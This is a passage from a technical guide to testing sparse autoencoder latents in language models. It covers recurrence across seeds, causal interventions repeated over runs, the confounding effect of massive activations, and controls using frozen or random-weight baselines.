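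The predictor is useful for choosing which latents to study first, or for ranking the latents of a published TopK SAE that would take too much compute to retrain. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular latent recurs. If the scores of stable and unstable latents follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.869 means that a cutoff that catches 90% of the unstable latents also catches 38% of the stable ones. Since 76% of the labelled latents were stable after 1 billion tokens, more than half of those caught would be stable. Including the latents with one match, which Lim and colleagues left out, would make the sorting even harder.

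The labels are also less reliable than a reappearance rate measured over many runs. For example, a latent that reappears half the time has a one-in-four chance of being labeled stable and the same chance of being labeled unstable. The result was stronger in a check with five seeds, where the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857.

In a new setting, running two or three repeats on a small part of the problem is a better check than trusting the classifier. A classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs at 1 billion. With 256 active latents per token, accuracy fell to 0.708, and only 3.4% of latents were stable. Lim and colleagues kept the data order fixed and did not test other SAE designs, so the prediction covers only new starting weights.

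### Objections to preferring recurrence

Every run in these experiments has the same loss, design and data, so they can all produce the same error. In the earlier example with two possible pairs of directions in a plane, an L1 penalty selects the same pair every time, whichever pair the network uses. *From Plato to Aristotle* makes the related conjecture that initialization and regularization determine whether runs find the same individual directions within a recurring subspace, but have less effect on whether they find the same subspace. The L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had the most recurring latents but reconstructed the activations least accurately, which is consistent with a shared error.

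Shared bias can't easily explain all of the agreement, because a much smaller share of latents recurred when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Recurrence therefore depends on something the language model learned. In the ICML version of their paper, they recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-weights result supports its use as a null check. Researchers need more evidence to use it as a test of faithfulness (whether a latent reflects what the model computes), since a bias could still determine how every run divides the same learned structure. They can reduce this risk by looking for the latent in an SAE of another design, such as JumpReLU instead of TopK, trained on different text.

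Many one-run latents have good explanations, including the Supreme Court latent described earlier. This is a reason to keep them, but not a reason to stop preferring latents that recur. A good explanation shows that a latent responds to something recognizable, but another run might divide the same legal text differently and get equally good explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason to keep one-run latents. When they trained their pooled dictionary further, some high-rate latents moved towards directions with lower rates, which they take as a sign that lower-rate directions help reconstruction.

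Selecting by recurrence also discards rare concepts more often than common ones, and a rare concept may be what an auditor is looking for. Missing it could do far more harm than investigating a latent produced by an accident of training. This is a good reason to include latents found in only one run in any search, but a weaker reason to trust them, because an unusual concept and an arbitrary division of the data can both produce a latent that fires rarely. Retraining the dictionaries on text with many more examples of the concept can help distinguish these cases. If the latent was missing from other runs only because examples were scarce, it should start to recur. If it still doesn't, the case that the model represents the concept as a single unit is weaker, though the model may represent it in another form.

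### What to do with a one-run latent that matters

Suppose the Supreme Court latent appears in one of five runs and the researcher's conclusion depends on it.

1. **Check that it is really missing.** Look at its best cosine similarity in each run, and make sure that the repeats trained for as long as the original.
2. **Look for a group.** Find the latents in the other runs that fire on the same passages, with the same split between choosing and testing as in a width comparison.
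3. **Check whether the group contains the direction.** Project the original decoder direction onto the space spanned by the group's directions, and calculate the share of its squared length that remains. Ten random directions in 768 dimensions would retain about 1.3%. Groups of the same size chosen for other kinds of legal text give a fairer baseline.
4. **Test the original direction itself.** Freeze it and measure its effect on new prompts.

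If a small group of latents covers the same passages and spans most of the direction in every run, the researcher can claim that the dictionaries consistently represent Supreme Court citations, but not that the model has a single feature for them. If no group does, but the direction works on new prompts, the researcher should claim only that one of five runs found a direction that raises the probability of Supreme Court citations. If the direction also fails on new prompts, the latent is a lead for further work and should not support the conclusion.

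## Testing a finding by causal intervention in every run

A latent can recur in every run without the language model depending on it. Researchers can test for dependence only by changing the latent and measuring the effect on the output. They should repeat this test in every run, because an effect measured in one dictionary may be specific to that dictionary.

### Three ways to change a latent

Let h be the model's activation on a token, z the latent's activation and d its decoder direction. To give the latent a new value z′, a researcher changes h to:

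h′ = h + (z′ − z) d

This leaves the rest of h unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of the SAE's error.

| Intervention | What changes | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | z′ is 0, or the latent's average value, or a value drawn from other text | The output depends on the latent's contribution on texts like these |
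| Steering | αd is added to h, whether or not the latent was active | Adding this direction is enough to produce the behaviour in this context |
| Activation patching | z′ is the latent's value on a second input | The difference in this latent accounts for part of the difference between the two outputs |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a latent is necessary and steering as evidence that it is sufficient, in both cases only for the inputs tested. Steering can bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate the latent. A model might write legal citations when a researcher adds the latent's direction, even if it never uses that direction to write them without steering.

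### From an effect to a purpose

Suppose ablating a Supreme Court latent makes the model complete fewer citations correctly. The latent might represent the court, but it might also carry the number format or mark that a citation has begun. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the component does. To establish a role, the paper recommends stating the operation the component is supposed to perform and predicting what an intervention on it should and should not change.

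If the Supreme Court latent is labeled correctly, ablating it should harm Supreme Court citations more than state court citations. Patching in its value from a Supreme Court citation should change the court the model names but not the year. If ablation harms every kind of citation equally, the latent matters, but its label is wrong.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) expresses this idea as a ratio for synthetic data with known features. It ablates a latent and divides the drop in the intended feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affects the intended feature about as much as it affects the others on average. In a language model, a researcher can compare the change on citation prompts with the change on other legal prompts.

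The outcome measured also has to suit the latent's proposed role. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a latent might support the same operation in every context without favouring the same words. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a name would raise the probability of a different name in each text, so averaging its effect on a fixed list of words could make it look useless.

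### What can hide or create an effect

A small ablation effect does not show that the model ignores the latent. Other latents may carry the same information, as in the bagged ensembles, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablating a single latent can understate the role of the group. The model can also compensate for the ablation, which is called self-repair. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input.

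A large effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues note that temporarily silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden change disturbs regions downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the silenced region contributes. Setting a latent to zero may similarly disturb a language model if the model rarely produces the resulting activation itself.

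Steering carries more of this risk, because the researcher chooses the strength. *Many Are My Names* sets the strength from the latent's peak activation and calls this a conventional heuristic. It therefore interprets only an effect's direction and consistency, and counts the effect only if it appears with both deterministic text generation and random sampling. Testing several strengths within the latent's normal range is a sensible further check.

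The sign of a match matters too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a match, found by absolute cosine, that pointed in the opposite direction. Steering pushed the output into the range where a ReLU outputs zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. With the correct sign, the effect was positive. For patching, the second input and the outcome measure can change the result, so researchers should choose both before looking at the runs.

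### A protocol for several runs

1. **Write down the rule that picks the latent.** One option is the closest match to the original latent, which tests whether its effect carries over to new runs. Another is the latent that best separates 500 Supreme Court citations from 500 other citations, which tests whether such SAEs reliably provide a latent with this effect. State what happens if no latent qualifies. For an ablation, it is reasonable to record an effect of zero.
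2. **Fix the intervention and the outcome.** This includes the strength, the token positions and the test texts, which must be separate from the texts used to pick the latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) leaves the first position unchanged in every intervention, a choice that can matter a great deal, as we will see below.
3. **Intervene in every run.** Use the same texts each time, and keep runs with disappointing results.
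4. **Ablate random latents in each run.** Choose perhaps 50 that fire about as often as the selected latent on the test texts. They should also have similar activation strengths, since a latent that fires as often but much more weakly is easy to beat.
5. **Test a simple supervised direction.** Subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then intervene along the result at a comparable strength. This direction doesn't depend on any SAE. If it works as well as the latent, the model's behaviour is no evidence that the dictionary found a special unit.
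6. **Reduce each run to one number.** Subtract the median effect of the random latents from the effect of the selected one. Calculate the average and its uncertainty from these numbers, one per run.

### Five runs, one of which fails

Suppose that ablation lowers the accuracy of citations by 12, 11, 13, 2 and 12 percentage points in five runs, after subtracting the effect of the random latents. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4.53. With five runs, the 95% interval for the mean uses a factor of 2.776 from the t distribution:

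10 ± 2.776 × 4.53 / √5 = 10 ± 5.6, or about 4.4 to 15.6

Suppose the researcher had only the first run and measured it on 10,000 tokens. If ablation makes 14% of the predictions wrong and corrects 2%, the effect is 12 percentage points, with a standard deviation across tokens of about 38 points. Treating the tokens as independent gives an interval of 11.3 to 12.7, which excludes the average over the five runs. Pooling the 50,000 tokens from all five runs gives an even narrower interval of roughly 9.7 to 10.3.

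Using more tokens makes the estimate for one dictionary more precise, but it doesn't show how another dictionary would differ. A confidence interval computed over tokens suits a claim about how one fixed direction behaves on new text, if the researcher resamples whole documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent. For a claim about what training finds, the sample size is the number of dictionaries, which is five.

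The interval over runs assumes that effects vary roughly normally between runs, and a single outlier among five makes this doubtful. It also describes only the average effect. Under the same assumption, the 95% range for one further run would be about −4 to 24, so the next run might show no effect. It is best to report all five values.

The failed run deserves investigation, not removal. Without it, the mean would be 12 and the interval 10.7 to 13.3. All five runs use the same language model, so the failure must come from the dictionary or the selection rule. There are several possibilities:

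- The rule picked the wrong latent. Another latent in the same dictionary may have the expected effect.
- Several latents share the work in this run. Ablating them together should then produce a larger effect.
- Training went badly. Its reconstruction error may be higher than in the other runs.
- The dictionary has no latent or small group for the concept. If the direction from another run still works, the finding about that direction stands, but this kind of SAE does not reliably recover it.

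These checks come after the main analysis, so a better latent found in this way does not replace the original value of 2.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested whether a penalty on an SAE's weights makes its latents better for steering. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of 900 samples without the penalty and 13.0% of 555 samples with it (p < 0.0001). However, the samples appear to come from one SAE per condition, with three prompts per latent. A p-value computed over these samples cannot show that another pair of training runs would differ in the same way.

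The comparison also includes only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. Counting the 115 excluded latents as failures lowers the rate with the penalty to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook state that their improvement applies only to the explained latents.

### When the largest effects are the least reproducible

Many studies use ablation to choose latents as well as to test them, for example by keeping the 50 whose removal does the most damage. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models such latents did not recur across runs, although their importance would seem to make recurrence likely.

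The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They can make one direction, the first principal component, account for nearly all the variance between activations. We call this the dominant direction. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, it accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

They trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, usually with five seeds per model, 64 active latents per token and a width four times the activation's length. They measured each latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. They matched latents by nearest neighbour on decoder directions, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

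In five of the models, an average of about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. Among 50 random latents, 19 to 27 would have lacked a match, depending on the model. The table shows the share of latents with a match in another run, before and after two remedies.

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned latents excluded | Top 50, direction removed before training |
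|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
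| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 latents had a match, compared with 46% of the top 150 and 60% of the top 300. Across all latents, the more important ones were slightly more likely to recur.

The result does not depend on a lucky choice of texts or seeds. Delisle and Tan repeated the GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds and resampled both the runs and the texts, which gave a 95% interval of 5.0% to 8.1% for the top 50. In the original experiment, resampling only the texts had given 5.5% to 5.5%, another interval that was narrow because it left out the variation between runs.

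### Why removing one latent does so much damage

An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point mostly elsewhere and cancel each other out. Delisle and Tan prove that there are infinitely many exact solutions of the second kind. A simplified version of their construction uses three dimensions, with the dominant direction along (1, 0, 0). One run learns two latents:

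(0.2, 0.98, 0) and (0.2, −0.98, 0)

Each latent fires at 25 to reconstruct the activation (10, 0, 0). Their contributions add in the first dimension (5 + 5) and cancel in the second (24.5 − 24.5). Ablating one latent leaves (5, −24.5, 0), an error of length 25. Ablating both leaves (0, 0, 0), an error of length 10, so removing one latent increases the reconstruction error more than removing both.

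Another run can also reconstruct perfectly with the latents (0.2, 0, 0.98) and (0.2, 0, −0.98). The cosine between any latent of the first run and any latent of the second is 0.04, so no latent has a match in the other run, although both pairs are important by the ablation test.

Real dictionaries show this pattern. Delisle and Tan measured each latent's alignment with the dominant direction as the squared cosine between the two. The latents in the example have an alignment of 0.04. Each model had between 38 and 106 latents with intermediate alignment, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of these intermediate latents had a match in another run. The few latents that pointed mainly along the dominant direction recurred in every run, and latents with almost no alignment recurred at the normal rate.

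To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 latent into a part along the dominant direction and a part outside it. Removing only the outside part, which leaves the dominant direction intact, still produced 97.5% of the total damage from the separate ablations in GPT-2 and 88% in Pythia-1.4B. The share was lower in some other models (78% in Pythia-6.9B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B), so broken cancellation may not explain all the damage there.

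The ablation effects are therefore real, but they mostly measure the effect of breaking one SAE's reconstruction and don't show that the language model uses the latent. The dominant direction itself does affect the model's predictions, since replacing its value with a single average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with the average for each token position left the loss at 3.93, so GPT-2's loss depends on the direction's typical value at each position but very little on how that value varies between texts.

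The dominant direction also distorts explained variance. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total is high because only about 0.1% of the variance lies outside that direction. When checking whether a failed run trained badly, researchers should measure reconstruction without the dominant direction.

### Remedies and exceptions

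The most thorough remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on the rest and add the direction back to the output. In the models with the problem, this raised the matched share of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. When the reconstruction replaced the original activation, the rise in the model's loss was 44% smaller in Qwen and 8% smaller in GPT-2.

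Penalizing the size of activations also works, because the two cancelling latents in the example above need 50 units of activation, while a single latent along the dominant direction needs only 10. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, and the matched share of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 95% to 100% in every model tested. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier toy example that the penalty itself helps runs agree.

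But the penalty has drawbacks. In the GPT-2 runs, 73% of the top 50 latents still had intermediate alignment with the dominant direction. Most of these latents now recurred, but they may still rank highly because they help rebuild that direction. In the separate ten-seed experiment, which clipped gradients to limit the size of training updates, the same nominal penalty left only 53 latents in use and almost no reconstruction outside the dominant direction. Anyone copying the setting should check both the number of latents in use and the reconstruction outside that direction.

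The easiest remedy is to exclude latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking, which needs no retraining and removed only 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use. The new top 50 had matched shares of 77.5% to 96%. Their effects were much smaller, averaging 0.013 nats in GPT-2, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. The same filter also helps when choosing random latents as controls, because a few aligned latents could greatly inflate the controls' average effect.

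In GPT-2, leaving the first token position out of the ranking raises the matched share from 5.5% to 70%, because the model's massive activations occur mainly there. This is unlikely to help in Qwen, where the dominant direction still holds 99.7% of the variance after that change. Replacing a latent with its average value instead of zero doesn't help in GPT-2, where it gives a matched share of 4%.

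The Gemma 2 models do not show the problem when researchers rank latents by ablation, probably because their dominant direction holds less of the variance. But when Delisle and Tan ranked latents by multiplying each activation by its gradient, a common shortcut, the share of the top 50 with a match fell to 45.5% for Gemma-2-2B and 16% for Gemma-2-9B. Results also vary by layer. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction held only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 already had a match.

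These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, and short training lowers agreement between runs. This may have affected the exact rates, but it cannot easily explain why the top 50 latents did so much worse than others in the same dictionaries. The remedies also do not solve the wider problem, because the share of latents that matched across whole dictionaries stayed between about 44% and 68% after the dominant direction was removed.

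### Repeating an intervention in new dictionaries

Few studies have repeated an intervention in SAEs trained with different seeds. The vision experiments in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* directly compare the effects of matched latents. Delisle and Tan give a language-model example using subject-verb agreement.

They patched up to five latents from each ranking's top 50. The patch came from a second sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse, so it should switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". A control patch came from a sentence where only another noun had changed, and it had to leave the preference unchanged. The table gives the five-latent patch's success rates in three runs, excluding aligned latents, and a 95% interval calculated over the runs.

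| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 34.5% | 32.2% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 25% to 39% |
| GPT-2 | 6.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 9.0% | −10% to 28% |

The original top 50 latents and the random latents had a 0% success rate in every run of both models. The Pythia result is consistent across runs, but three runs give little information about the size of the GPT-2 effect. An interval computed only from the 512 prompts in GPT-2's second run would be about 14% to 21%, which excludes the success rates of both other runs.

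The choice of latents made no difference in Gemma-2-2B, where success was about 65% with or without the correction. In Pythia-160M, every ranking failed. A second set of experiments edited the SAE's reconstruction. Success rates were higher on agreement, but most models showed only small gains at identifying who received something. The correction therefore makes useful latents easier to find in some cases, but it doesn't guarantee that one latent or a small group controls a behaviour.

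Delisle and Tan also replaced the selected latents with their closest matches in another run. The average success rate stayed at 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and fell from 9.0% to 8.9% in GPT-2. This is good evidence that the effects carry over between runs, but the replacements were very similar to the original latents, with an average cosine of about 0.96 in Pythia and 0.83 in GPT-2.

### Can the conclusion hold when the latents change?

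In principle, a causal finding can hold across runs even when their individual latents don't match. In the three-dimensional example, the two runs have no matching latents, and ablating one latent causes different errors in each run. But ablating both latents in either run removes the same vector, (10, 0, 0), so a conclusion about the pair holds in both runs.

*PhysSAE* claims a similar result for networks trained to solve physics equations. The study used three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs for each network. Only about 1% to 2% of the latents matched between SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper nevertheless argues that ablating a latent for a physical concept reliably changes the solution mainly in a limited region of space and time.

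The published experiment picks and ablates latents only in the first SAE for each network. It therefore measures localisation across seeds of the studied network, but compares latents across seeds of the SAE. Localisation is stable and the latents are not, but this does not show that the effect survives when a different SAE seed changes the latents.

The evidence for stable localisation is also weak. The paper reports a standard deviation across network seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives values from 0.11 to 0.33. Those values may include differences between concepts, but the table doesn't show the figures below 0.05. The comparison with random latents is unclear too. By the paper's definition, a negative score means the chosen latent has the more localised effect, but the average score was positive for four equations, and the paper treats positive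 scores as a success.

The design of *PhysSAE* makes localised effects easy to find. It intervenes just before the network's final linear step, so the change in the output at each point is the latent's activation multiplied by a constant. A latent that fires only in a small region will therefore always have a localised effect. This may explain much of the advantage *PhysSAE* has over principal component analysis, whose components are usually active everywhere.

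The vision experiments suggest that the effects of single latents carry over mainly when the latents match. Whether groups of unmatched latents can support the same causal conclusion is still largely untested. *PhysSAE* already has the 54 SAEs needed for a first test. The test would pick a latent or small group for each concept in every SAE and compare the ablation effects within each network.

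## Controls for results that would appear without a real feature

Retraining an SAE cannot show whether a latent responds to reasoning or to a word that often appears alongside it. Suppose a researcher compares worked solutions to maths problems with ordinary web text. In each of five runs, one latent fires far more on the solutions, and its direction matches across all five. That latent could respond only to the word "wait", which worked solutions often contain. A latent for the word would recur just as reliably as one for reasoning, because every run uses training text in which the two occur together.

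Four controls can expose mistakes of this kind. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive, under the same cost assumptions as before.

| Control | Extra cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and test the latent on different texts | Almost none | The latent fits the labels by luck |
| Change the input | Minutes for one latent | The latent responds to a word or style that accompanies the concept |
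| Train SAEs with random, frozen parts | About 2 GPU-hours for three on Gemma-2-2B | Any large dictionary would score as well |
| Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | About 3.4 GPU-hours for each random copy of Gemma-2-2B | The result comes from the text or the architecture, not from what the model learned |

### Choosing and testing on different texts

Among 16,384 latents, some will fit any set of labels by luck. Suppose 50 of 100 texts contain Supreme Court citations, and 2,000 latents each fire on five of the 100 texts for reasons unrelated to courts. Each of these latents has a 2.8% chance of firing only on citation texts, so about 56 will. On fresh texts, these 56 would fire equally often with and without citations.

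The simplest protection is the split already recommended for groups of latents. The researcher chooses a latent using one half of the texts and tests it on the other, without dividing any document between the halves. If the latent fails and the researcher tries the runner-up, the second half is no longer a fair test, so it helps to keep a third set in reserve.

When there is too little text to split, researchers can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search and record the score of the best latent. After B shuffles, the p-value is:

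p = (1 + shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(20 + 1), or 0.048. This formula comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond. The paper reproduces this error with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. Some of the model's internal components still correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05 before correction.

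Splitting and shuffling can't rule out a latent that responds to some other difference between the two groups of texts. If all the citation texts are court opinions and the rest are news, a latent for legal prose will pass both tests.

### Changing the input to test rival explanations

Researchers need inputs that contain the concept without what usually accompanies it, or the reverse, to tell the two apart. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such inputs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test latents that a common method selects as reasoning features. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset across six open models. The main results cover 14 of these combinations, from Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2 and had 16,384 latents, while the SAE for the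 DeepSeek model had 65,536.

1. They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two datasets of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from general web text, in pieces of 64 tokens.
2. For each latent, they took its highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the highest values.
3. They found the tokens and short phrases on which each of these latents fired most strongly.
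4. They inserted a few of them into the web text, in several ways, and calculated d between the altered and original texts.

In the main results, the selected latents separated the two kinds of text well, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04. But inserting tokens was enough to activate 45% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, if effects as small as d = 0.2 are counted. Across the 14 settings combined, 44% of the latents showed a large effect (d of 0.8 or more), and 26% showed a negligible one.

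Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 of the remaining latents in each setting, 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro up to ten rounds to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the latent above half of its highest activation on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of reasoning text that kept the latent below 5% of that activation. Gemini judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

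The token result is good evidence that this selection method mostly finds latents for words and phrases. The finding that none of the 248 latents passed is harder to interpret, because ten rounds of deliberate search might find failures in almost any detector, and the same model wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement. Including a few latents with an uncontroversial meaning in future tests would show whether any latent can pass. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which their tests of single latents would miss.

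Sparsity itself may favour the cue over the reasoning. In a simplified model, Ma and colleagues split the activation on reasoning text into a cue, which always has the same direction, and a part that varies with the wording and the steps of the argument. Suppose the cue has length 1 and the varying part has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 100 dimensions. With a perfect dictionary and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, the best code shrinks every coordinate by 0.25 and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75, but the other coordinates are typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. The code keeps at most 1.4% of the varying part's squared length. The penalty is the same for every seed, so every run would tend to learn the cue.

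The Supreme Court latent has rivals of its own, and a few dozen short texts are enough to test them.

| Rival explanation | Text to try | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|
| It detects the abbreviation "U.S." | News about the U.S. economy | The latent fires |
| It detects any legal citation | Citations of state courts | The latent fires as strongly |
| It detects legal prose | Court opinions with the citations removed | The latent still fires |
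| It detects one way of writing the citation | Supreme Court citations without full stops | The latent stops firing |

### Comparing with SAEs that are partly random

A latent can pass these tests and still be no better than one from a dictionary with random parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used synthetic data to show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the true features. They created 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. When every feature was equally common, TopK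 recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change, so training can only adjust when each latent fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
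- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token. The probing score is the accuracy of the best single latent at recognising a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces, for example, the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to change the country the model names but not the language. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

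| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

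Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their table doesn't support a claim that strong. No single baseline comes close on every measure, and their headline figures use the best baseline for each. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds per comparison, the tests could easily have missed further differences. Still, the gaps are small enough that a good score means little without a baseline to compare it with.

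The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. The decoder's success therefore shows that partial learning is enough to achieve these scores. The strictly frozen decoder is a better test of random directions, and it did much worse at causal editing.

Some of the ties between frozen and trained SAEs may come from the measures. An edit that changes nothing preserves every other fact, so it should score about 0.5 on causal editing. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Chanin audited the widely used SAEBench tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, partly by rescoring the same SAE with different seeds, and found two of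 the measures too unreliable to use and the others noisier than the field had assumed.

Frozen SAEs would fail to agree between seeds, a test that ordinary SAEs often pass. Two soft-frozen latents from different seeds that both move as far as they can towards the same feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). A match at 0.7 between independent runs is therefore evidence that training moved both latents a long way towards the same direction. The earlier warning about runs that share their starting weights matters most early in training. After 10% of training, many decoder directions in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine near 0.8 with their starting points, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86.

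Researchers can test a claim about a single latent by applying the same selection rule to the trained SAE and to each frozen one, then comparing the chosen latents on the test texts. If the best latent in a frozen SAE recognises Supreme Court citations with 93% accuracy and the best in the trained SAE does so with 94%, the accuracy is no evidence that training found a special latent.

### Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

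A trained SAE can also find clear patterns in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters and on several random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

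A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. On the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower, so a clear gap in a small model may not hold in a larger one.

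SAEs trained on random networks probably learn explainable latents because a random network still passes on information about its input. In most of the random versions, each token has a fixed vector, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to learn a latent for that token, which is easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues replaced the token vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, the explanation scores fell to near chance.

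Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, but in random ones it was generally lower and did not increase, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2 showed that recurrence also separates trained networks from random ones.

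The formula for shuffled labels works here too, with B random networks in place of B shuffles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies it to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. With 100 random copies of BERT as the comparison, the results depended on the property:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.
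- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

A third test, on Pythia-160M, predicted the location of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model had learned something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Because this test kept the trained embeddings, it measured what the later layers add; measuring what the whole model learned would require randomising the embeddings too.

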